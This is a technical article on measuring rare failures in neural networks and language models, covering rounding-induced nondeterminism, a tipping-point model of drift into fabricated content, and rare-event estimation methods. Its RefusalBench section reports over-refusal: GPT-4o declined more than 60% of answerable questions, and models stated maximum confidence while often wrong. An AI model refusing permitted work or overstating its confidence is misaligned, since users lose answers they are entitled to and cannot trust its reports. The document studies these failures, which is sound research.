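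Adding noise during training did not remove the weakness either. When the classifier had to tell aeroplanes from cars, training with the strongest noise drawn from a ball cut test accuracy from 96.5% to 84.6%, and the share of correctly classified test images that the attack fooled fell only from 87% to 71%. For birds and cats, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 78.6%, and the share fooled rose from 90% to 93%.

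### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system passes N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact version for small medical trials, where a harmful side effect may not appear simply because there are few patients.

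After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. Measuring a small probability takes even more tests than bounding it. According to *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016), plain random sampling needs more than 10^(k+2) samples to estimate a probability of about 10^(−k) to within 10%, though guided sampling methods can need fewer.

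Running more tests also adds little information about where the boundary is. If 2,000 random changes leave an image's label intact, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.0015, so a flat boundary must be at least 3.0σ away. A billion tests without a label change, half a million times as many, would raise this distance to only 5.8σ.

Passing all N tests supports this limit with 95% confidence but does not prove it, because a system with a failure probability of exactly 3/N would still pass them all one time in twenty. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore says that samples cannot verify that a failure probability is below a given level.

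The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were before they trust a count of zero. If an automatic checker catches only 60% of harmful outputs, 10,000 tests without an alarm give a limit of 0.05%, not 0.03%. The rule further assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 100 questions and rephrases each one 100 times, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100 and the limit is 3%.

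Finally, the tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in use. For the image at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a system tested with noise of σ = 0.2 passes all 10,000 tests with a probability of 99.7%, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the noise in use has σ = 0.3, the true failure rate is 0.043%, which is above that limit and amounts to about 430,000 failures in a billion uses.

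## Abrupt changes while a language model writes

A language model answers a question by making hundreds or thousands of classifications in a row. At each step, the model scores every token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats with the longer text. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score, or logit. This involves no randomness, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

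When the score gap between the top two tokens at a step is close to zero, the model is near a decision boundary, and a tiny change in the logits can swap their order. The new top token becomes part of the input to every later step, so the tiny change can lead to a different answer.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for a swap. Let z(v) be the logit of token v in one computation, w the winning token, and Δz(v) the difference between a second computation's logit for v and the first's. Leaving aside exact ties, the winner changes if and only if some rival v satisfies

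Δz(v) − Δz(w) > z(w) − z(v).

Another token can overtake the top-scoring one only if the difference between their logits changes by more than the original gap. If no logit changes by more than δ, that difference changes by at most 2δ, so a token that leads by more than 2δ keeps the top score.

### Rounding and batch size

Computers round numbers to a limited number of binary digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores 7 digits after the leading one, FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total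 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified dependence on batch size as a primary reason most online language models seem to answer the same prompt inconsistently. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people's requests arrive at the same time.

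Yuan and colleagues show one such swap. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. By the softmax formula, the gap between the two words' logits shrank from 0.125 to almost nothing. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step could explain the whole change.

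Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, was the least stable. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the settings of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems, 5.7 points in FP16 and zero in FP32. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 point, although more than 90% of the responses differed somewhere between settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These figures combine the effects of chips and batch size, but Yuan and colleagues also illustrate that changing the batch size alone can alter a response.

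Du and colleagues isolated the effect of rounding by running the same models on the same chip, one prompt at a time, in two number formats, BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in the same format were bit-for-bit identical, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and the task. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly tied at the first token that differed. In matched cases where the answers agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 5.9.

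The other 29 cases had gaps of at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute them to rounding error accumulated earlier in the computation. A repair experiment supports this division. They recomputed the last layer in FP32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. The share of identical answers rose from 41% to 63%, so the repair resolved 22 of the 30 ties. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above, where error from the earlier layers dominated.

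Longer answers have more chances to split. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of a swap, 54% of answers would split within 256 tokens and nearly all within 10,000. This helps explain why reasoning models are the least stable.

Many splits are harmless. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote programs in the two formats, only 26% of the texts were identical, but for 97.6% of the problems both programs passed or both failed. The same model's mathematics answers were less stable. Of 100 problems, it solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, including 9 that it solved only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. A tester who knew the BF16 results could have predicted the model's accuracy in FP16, but not which of the solved problems it would now get wrong. With a more accurate model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 2% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

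### Sampling at non-zero temperature

Most chatbots draw each token at random instead of always taking the top one. The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by F, its probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−F/T)).

At temperature T = 0.7, a change in F from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers this probability from 50.4% to 49.6%. Under greedy decoding, which is the limit as T approaches zero, the same change lowers it from 100% to 0%. The transition zone described earlier has width 4.4T/g instead of 4.4/g, so lowering the temperature narrows it.

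Runs from the same prompt can still produce different text, because the model samples one token at a time and continues from it. Suppose the first of two candidate tokens leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the first token's probability falls from 50.4% to 49.6%, the chance of a correct answer falls only from 55.3% to 54.7%, although two runs will pick different tokens about half the time. A small change in token probabilities therefore changes the prompt's failure probability only slightly, even though any single answer remains unpredictable.

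Small changes can still add up over a long text. The probability of a particular text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a change in the prompt lowers each of 1,000 token probabilities by 1%, the probability of that exact text falls by a factor of about 23,000. If it raises some token probabilities and lowers others, the effects largely cancel.

Averaging over repeated samples makes measured accuracy more stable. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at T = 0.7 in six settings with different batch sizes and numbers of chips. In BF16, the standard deviation of average AIME accuracy across these settings was 1.7 points with 16 attempts at each problem and 0.4 with 64. They attribute the remaining variation largely to rounding, but chance could explain it equally well. Sixteen attempts at 30 problems give 480 answers, whose average would have a standard error of up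 to 2.3 points from random sampling alone. With 64 attempts, FP32 varied more than BF16 although it rounds less, which also suggests chance.

### The tipping-point model

Rounding matters only when the top two scores are already close. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) proposes a reason why the scores for good and bad content might move closer together as a model writes, until their order reverses.

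Their model reduces a language model to a single attention head and represents each of four types of content as a vector: neutral (A), good (B), other (C) and bad (D). At each step, the head takes the dot product of the latest item's vector with the vector of every item so far, itself included. Softmax turns these dot products into weights, and the weighted average of the items' vectors is the context vector N. Under greedy decoding, the next item is the type whose vector has the largest dot product with N.

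Suppose the model has written n items of type B after a prompt with items P₁, P₂ and so on. Each prompt item then has a weight proportional to e^(Pᵢ·B), and each B has a weight proportional to e^(B·B). Setting N·B equal to N·D and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [sum over the prompt of e^(Pᵢ·B) × (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)] / [e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give this form for a prompt of any length. The numerator is the lead that the prompt gives B over D. The denominator is the amount of that lead that each new B removes. If it is positive, a run of good content makes bad content more likely.

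The denominator is positive only if B·D is larger than B·B, which is possible only if D is a longer vector than B. If all content vectors had the same length, the model could produce bad content from the start, but not after a run of good content.

### A worked example

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) apply the model to a legal brief in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. Their scenario follows *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They represent neutral facts with the vector A = (0.4, −0.3), sound legal argument with B = (0.8, 0), an unsettled legal question with C = (−0.2, −0.2) and fabricated law with D = (0.9, 0.5). They chose these vectors for illustration rather than measuring them in a real model.

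The prompt is ACCA. N starts at (0.140, −0.257), and its dot product is 0.133 with A and 0.112 with B, so the model writes an A. It then writes a second A, which changes N to (0.234, −0.272). The dot product is now 0.175 with A and 0.187 with B, so the model switches to legal argument.

The text so far contains four As and two Cs. Each A contributes e^0.32 × 0.11 = 0.151 to B's lead over D, and each C contributes e^(−0.16) × 0.12 = 0.102, for a total of 0.810. Each B removes e^0.64 × 0.08 = 0.152. Dividing gives 5.34, so the model writes six Bs before it turns to D. Computing the context vector directly gives the same answer:

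| Bs written so far | N·B | N·D | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.187 | 0.075 | B |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.225 | B |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.370 | B |
| 5 | 0.453 | 0.450 | B |
| 6 | 0.472 | 0.477 | D |

A reader sees six sound passages and then an invented case. But the score gap shrinks steadily from 0.112 to 0.003 before the change, so software with access to the scores could warn of it. In the stable regions discussed earlier, by contrast, the output stays almost constant until close to the edge.

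In Restrepo and colleagues' example, the unsettled question (C) delays the change to D, although they call it the main destabilising element. With the same four As and no Cs, B's lead would be 0.606 and the model would turn to D after four Bs instead of six. This effect depends on the direction chosen for C. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) uses the same A, B and D, and shows that C = (0.2, 0.2) brings the change forward to just after the first B. The example therefore does not support the general claim that unsettled legal questions trigger fabrication.

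### Tests on real models

In the same paper, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. For each topic, they averaged the internal activations for six good phrases to obtain B, and for six bad phrases to obtain D. They obtained A from the prompt plus one generated token. They then generated 300 tokens with greedy decoding and recorded when the output first became bad. They had 18 combinations of model and prompt, excluding a factual control prompt.

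The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, but always predicting immediate bad output would have been right in 13. A method that is right 72% of the time would get at least 16 of 18 cases right about 9% of the time. The cases also come from only three prompts, so they are not independent. The evidence that the formula is better than always making the same prediction is therefore weak.

The token-level record of when the output turned bad also used dot products between the model's activations and the same vectors B and D, so some agreement with the prediction is built in. As a more independent check, Johnson and Huo had another language model label each sentence, and its labels fully matched human labels. In 16 of the 18 cases, the sentence labels and the token-level record agreed on whether bad content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which is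 true but produced activations resembling those for a false statement. "Bad" sentences also included off-topic and degenerate text, which small models often produce, so the test covers much more than harmful or false advice.

In July 2026, Huo and Johnson, in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to many layers. They describe their earlier one-head model as a limiting case with "massive over-simplifications". In the new version, each layer adds a weighted mixture of the vectors so far to the vector already at each position. After a prompt A and a run of Bs, the latest vector, up to a scale factor, is sA + (1 − s)B, where s is the share that comes from the prompt. When B·D is larger than B·B and the prompt favours B, the output turns to D once s falls below

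B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)],

which is 0.42 for the vectors in the legal example. Extra layers delay the change because they carry more of the prompt forward to later positions. In one version of the model, the delay levels off after about five layers, while in another it keeps growing with depth.

Huo and Johnson added the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B to the original six models. Their rule correctly separated immediate from delayed changes in 19 of 21 cases. This test again compares a dot product computed from the activations with a later record based on the same kind of dot product. It mainly shows that activations near the start of an answer contain information about the content that follows. It doesn't test whether the formula predicts how many good sentences come before a bad one, which is what a user would most want to know.

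Part of the theory carries over to large models. In a standard transformer, the final logits are dot products between the last activation vector and a vector for each token, so the highest-scoring token changes only when one dot product overtakes another. The steady drift toward bad content may not carry over, because the formula for n* leaves out the learned matrices, the parallel attention heads and the layers between attention steps, all of which can change the direction of the drift. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that safety training could separate good and bad content enough to prevent the change for particular prompts.

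Evidence from commercial models is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. They argue that this pattern fits their theory, but without access to the model's internal vectors they could not calculate n*. For large systems, the theory is a hypothesis about how good output turns bad, and nobody can yet use it to estimate the probability of failure.

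### Refusing to answer from flawed documents

Another abrupt change occurs when a model answers from documents supplied with the question. It should answer if the documents are good enough and decline if they are too flawed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding controlled flaws to questions and documents that models had previously handled correctly. For example, a document may give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or omit the name the question asks for.

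They wrote 176 kinds of change in six categories and graded each flaw as low, medium or high. A model should resolve a low-level flaw and answer, but refuse at the other two levels, so the correct refusal rate jumps from 0% at the low level to 100% at the medium and high levels. On the version with 1,600 short questions, GPT-4o wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones and correctly declined about 96% of the rest. Its refusal rate rose with the severity of the flaw, but was already much too high at the low level.

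Three severity levels are too few to show whether refusals rise suddenly or gradually. The average refusal rate would rise smoothly even if a model switched abruptly from answering to refusing on each question, as long as the switches were spread across different severities. A smooth average would therefore not mean that an engineer could predict the response to a particular document.

Refusing for the right reason is harder. The best model on the short questions, Claude-4-Sonnet, refused and named the correct type of flaw in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On questions with several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, more than 73% of the responses gave the maximum level, although only 40% to 69% of them were correct. Stated confidence would therefore give a user little warning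 that a model was answering from a document it should have rejected.

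## Estimating rare failures with guided sampling and calculation

Plain random sampling needs so many draws to measure a small failure probability because almost all of them land on inputs that the system handles correctly. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. After N draws x₁, …, x_N from q, the estimate of the failure probability is

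(1/N) × [sum over the failing draws of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)].

The ratio p/q is the weight of a draw. A failing input that q makes 1,000 times as common has a weight of 1/1,000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure probability, as long as q(x) is above zero for every failing input that can occur in use. Each such input makes up a share q(x) of the draws and adds p(x)/q(x) each time, so it contributes p(x) on average, and these contributions add up to the failure probability. If q(x) = 0 for a failing input, it is never drawn, and the estimate is too low by p(x) on average.

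Suppose a prompt consists of two words drawn independently, each of which is "red" with probability 0.001, and a model fails only when both are "red". The failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If q makes each word "red" half the time, a quarter of the draws fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4×10⁻⁶. The expected estimate is a quarter of that weight, or 10⁻⁶, which equals the true probability. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 5.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 330 million draws to get the same standard error.

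The best q draws only failing inputs, in the same proportions as p. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single draw gives it exactly. Building this q requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approximate it by searching for failures.

### Several larger probabilities in place of one tiny one

Multilevel splitting approaches a failure in stages. It needs a score S that measures progress towards the failure, such as the highest wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which marks the failure itself. The failure probability is then

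P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_{K−1}).

If each of six factors is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁶. Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample.

The adaptive version chooses the thresholds as it goes. It might start with 1,000 random inputs, called particles, and set the first threshold so that 100 of them reach it. It replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100. It then moves every particle by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take a particle below the threshold. The steps follow a rule that keeps the particles distributed like random inputs that reach the threshold. It sets the next threshold at the level that 100 of the moved particles reach, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the failure.

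For normal noise and a flat boundary 4.75 standard deviations away, the six thresholds lie at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations. If the particles at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be 9.5% for each factor and about 23% for their product. Plain sampling would need about 18 million draws for the same accuracy. Splitting uses 6,000 particles, but the steps between levels also require network runs.

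In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multilevel splitting to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes an image classifier violate a required property, such as keeping the correct label. Formal verification only determines whether a violation exists, while their estimate also measures how common violations are. However, if their search finds no violation, that is only statistical evidence that none exists. They report that the method gave accurate estimates, matched the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks.

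In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. A network passes at a given input if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. They also derived guarantees for the test that hold for a finite number of samples.

### A language-model test with known answers

Unlike an image, a prompt cannot be changed by arbitrarily small steps. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose a version of the problem for text. They estimate the probability that a chosen target token gets the highest logit when the prompt is drawn at random from a stated distribution. The model uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the prompt.

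The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions in which every token is independent of the others. One distribution consists of hexadecimal characters, another of tokens from Python code ending in a colon. Running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution gave reference probabilities. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) prompts, so plain sampling would often miss even the most common targets.

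Two of their methods use importance sampling. Independent-token sampling (ITGIS in the paper) raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's logit. At position i, it uses

qᵢ(x) proportional to pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is the token's average effect on the target logit, estimated from gradients, and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. With T = 1, a token with s = 2 becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to one with s = 0. But the effect of a token can depend on its neighbours. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no choice of separate probabilities for the two positions captures the rule.

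Random-walk sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole prompt. It samples from a distribution q(x) proportional to p(x) × e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. The walk moves between prompts by replacing one token at a time, using gradients to propose replacements. An acceptance rule makes it visit prompts roughly in proportion to q(x).

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses random prompts instead of searching for them. It records the model's last activation vector for 65,536 prompts and rescales these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the shortest vector in this space that would produce the target token, much as structural engineers look for the nearest point on a failure surface. It splits each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder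 to make 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target, which sorting allows QLD to calculate without checking every pair.

The gain is largest when the part and the remainder contribute equally to the rare output. Each then needs to be only moderately unusual, and Wu and Hilton calculate that an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. There is no gain if the output depends on only one of them. The pairing also assumes that the two are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if z is a standard normal variable, z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z².

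Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, while one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero would cost infinity, so before scoring they adjust each method's outputs with a fitted formula, which replaces zeros with a small positive number. The average losses were:

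| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling. Independent-token sampling got worse as the models got deeper, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens. Even the best result on the four-layer model is poor, since overestimating every probability about elevenfold would give the same loss of 1.48.

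The fitted formula also uses the reference probabilities, which an engineer assessing a new model would not have. The table therefore shows which method's outputs contain the most information about the true probability, but the raw outputs may be much less accurate.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, prompt distributions and range of probabilities but scored the raw outputs. They also introduced a method that applies splitting to the model's activations, which can change continuously.

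Like QLD, their method records activations near the output for 65,536 random prompts and rescales them. It then fits a separate Student-t distribution to each coordinate. This is a bell curve with more probability far from the centre than a normal curve. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the model outputs the target when the score reaches zero.

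The method starts with 2,000 recorded activations and keeps the highest-scoring 40% at each level. At that rate, a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 levels and one of 10⁻⁹ about 23. Between levels, the method proposes 900 moves for each activation. Each move combines random noise with a step along the gradient of the fitted distribution, which pulls activations back towards typical values. The method rejects any move that scores below the current threshold, so the thresholds drive the activations towards the target. For each token, the method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and about three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

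Parulekar and Liu replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate r, their loss is

p^(α−2) × [integral from p to r of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt].

The small number ε keeps the integral finite at r = 0, and α sets the relative cost of guessing too low. The factor p^(α−2) makes a given relative error cost about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly, and α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions equally:

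| Error | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

### Why the best method depends on the cost of error

The averages over the eight prompt distributions put the methods in a different order for each value of α:

| Layers | α | Independent-token sampling | Random-walk sampling | QLD | Activation splitting |
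|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Both importance-sampling methods perform poorly here because they often find no prompt that produces the target and so return zero. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε of 3.5×10⁻¹², an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 334. Wu and Hilton's fitted formula had hidden this problem. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD code, which improved its results.

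Activation splitting does best when errors in both directions are penalized equally, although its lead on the two-layer model is negligible because of the hexadecimal prompts. On the other seven distributions, splitting averages 19 and QLD averages 52.

QLD does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily than overestimates. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and with α = 2 the penalty for this is small. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes falls far below it, and a few such errors largely determine its score. An engineer deciding whether a dangerous output is rare enough to allow a release might therefore prefer QLD, while one who has to divide limited checking time among many possible failures might prefer splitting. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

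QLD tends to overestimate, but nobody can rely on that as a safety margin because it sometimes underestimates severely. With α = 2, even an estimate of 1 for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of only about 20, so overestimates alone can't explain QLD's average loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model.

The advantage of splitting is also limited to rare outputs. For tokens with probabilities above about 5×10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models even with α = 1.5. For the rarest tokens, the reference values are uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² prompts, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with all tokens weighted equally, but it still beat QLD when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

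### Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer

Running an estimation method again gives almost no information about how wrong its estimate is. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times for each of 264 target tokens. Splitting estimates for the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.26 or less (one standard deviation). The errors varied far more between tokens, by factors of between 5 and more than 1,000 depending on the model and prompt distribution. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale.

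The largest underestimates seem to come from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied its shape for 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal prompts. With a normal curve, the estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were at least 1,000 times too low. With the standard Student-t curve, only one was that far off, and with a still heavier-tailed curve, none were. The same changes made little difference on two other prompt distributions. The particles mixed well between levels, so more computation would probably not have corrected these errors.

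Splitting measures a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of real activations. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any prompt, and QLD's combined vectors have the same weakness.

### Flat scores and missed regions

Abrupt boundaries cause a different problem for splitting, which relies on the score rising before the failure. Suppose z is a standard normal variable and the score is ReLU(z − 4) − 0.75, which reaches zero at z = 4.75. The failure probability is 10⁻⁶, as in the earlier flat-boundary example. The score is −0.75 for every z up to 4, and z exceeds 4 only once in about 32,000 draws, so in 97% of runs all 1,000 starting particles have the same score. There is then no basis for selecting survivors, and the particles move at random until one passes 4. If the score jumped straight from −0.75 to above zero at 4.75, splitting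 would be no better than plain sampling.

Splitting can still work when the score is nearly flat, because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of their differences. For example, the score 10·tanh(10t) is flat far from the boundary and steep near it, but it ranks inputs by distance just as the straight line 10t does. But unrelated variation between inputs can hide the order, and rounding can erase it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10·tanh(10t) rounds to the same value for all inputs farther than about 0.9 from the boundary. In BF16, this happens beyond about 0.32.

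Parulekar and Liu's method avoids part of this difficulty because only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication separate the activations it models from the logits. Abrupt changes in earlier layers therefore cannot flatten the score, but they may split the activations into clusters. A single bell curve fitted to two clusters would place too much probability in the gap between them, and might place too little where the rare output occurs. Parulekar and Liu did not test this directly.

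Importance sampling can underestimate the failure probability when failures occur in separate regions and it rarely samples one of them. Suppose the model in the two-word example also fails when both words are "blue", and each word is "blue" with probability 0.003. This adds 9×10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. An engineer who knows only about "red" uses the same q as before, which draws "red" half the time and shares the other half among the remaining words in their usual proportions. Each word is then "blue" with a probability of about 0.0015, and 1,000 draws contain no all-blue prompt in 99.8% of runs. Nearly every run therefore gives about 10⁻⁶, with an apparent error of 5.5%, when the true figure is ten times higher. About one run in 440 includes an all-blue prompt with a weight of 4, which gives an estimate of about 0.004, or 400 times the true figure. The estimate is still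 unbiased because these rare overestimates offset the common underestimates.

A non-linear boundary makes missing a failure region more likely, because the gradient at one failure may not point towards another. Splitting can also miss a region if the score rises gradually on the way to one failure region but stays flat until just before a second, because the early thresholds then discard the particles near the second.

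Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a way to avoid missing any failure region. They use abstract interpretation, which follows whole sets of inputs through the network at once, to compute a region that contains every failure along with some harmless inputs. They then use importance sampling to correct for the harmless inputs. If the computed region covers most of the input space, however, sampling inside it is little better than plain sampling.

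For some systems, the probability of an output is easy to calculate even though searching for an input that produces it is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

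### Calculating the answer from the weights

If the inputs follow a known probability distribution, an engineer can in principle calculate how a network's outputs are distributed without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes such a calculation for multilayer perceptrons (the plain layered networks discussed earlier) with random weights. For a given set of weights, the method estimates the average value of each output over inputs made of independent standard normal numbers.

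The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, every unit's weighted sum is exactly normal, and its average and variance follow directly from the weights. If the sum has average m and standard deviation s, the average output of a ReLU is

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s),

where Φ is the same function as in the flat-boundary formula and φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve. For m = 0 and s = 1, this gives 0.399. Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to estimate the same number with a standard error of 1%.

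The ReLU outputs are no longer normally distributed. But each unit in the next layer sums many of them with random weights, so its input is close to normal if the layer is wide. The method can therefore apply the same formula again, as long as it also tracks how the units vary together.

To reduce the remaining error, Wu and colleagues also track higher cumulants. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape, beginning with its averages and covariances. From the third order on, they are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of activations is from normal. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight.

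Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough error tolerance, their best algorithm needs about 1/n of the time that sampling needs for the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU networks support it. In networks of width 256, when both methods used the same number of arithmetic operations, the new method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Counting operations instead of time also favours the new method, because its current code spends most of its running time on minor steps that add little to the count.

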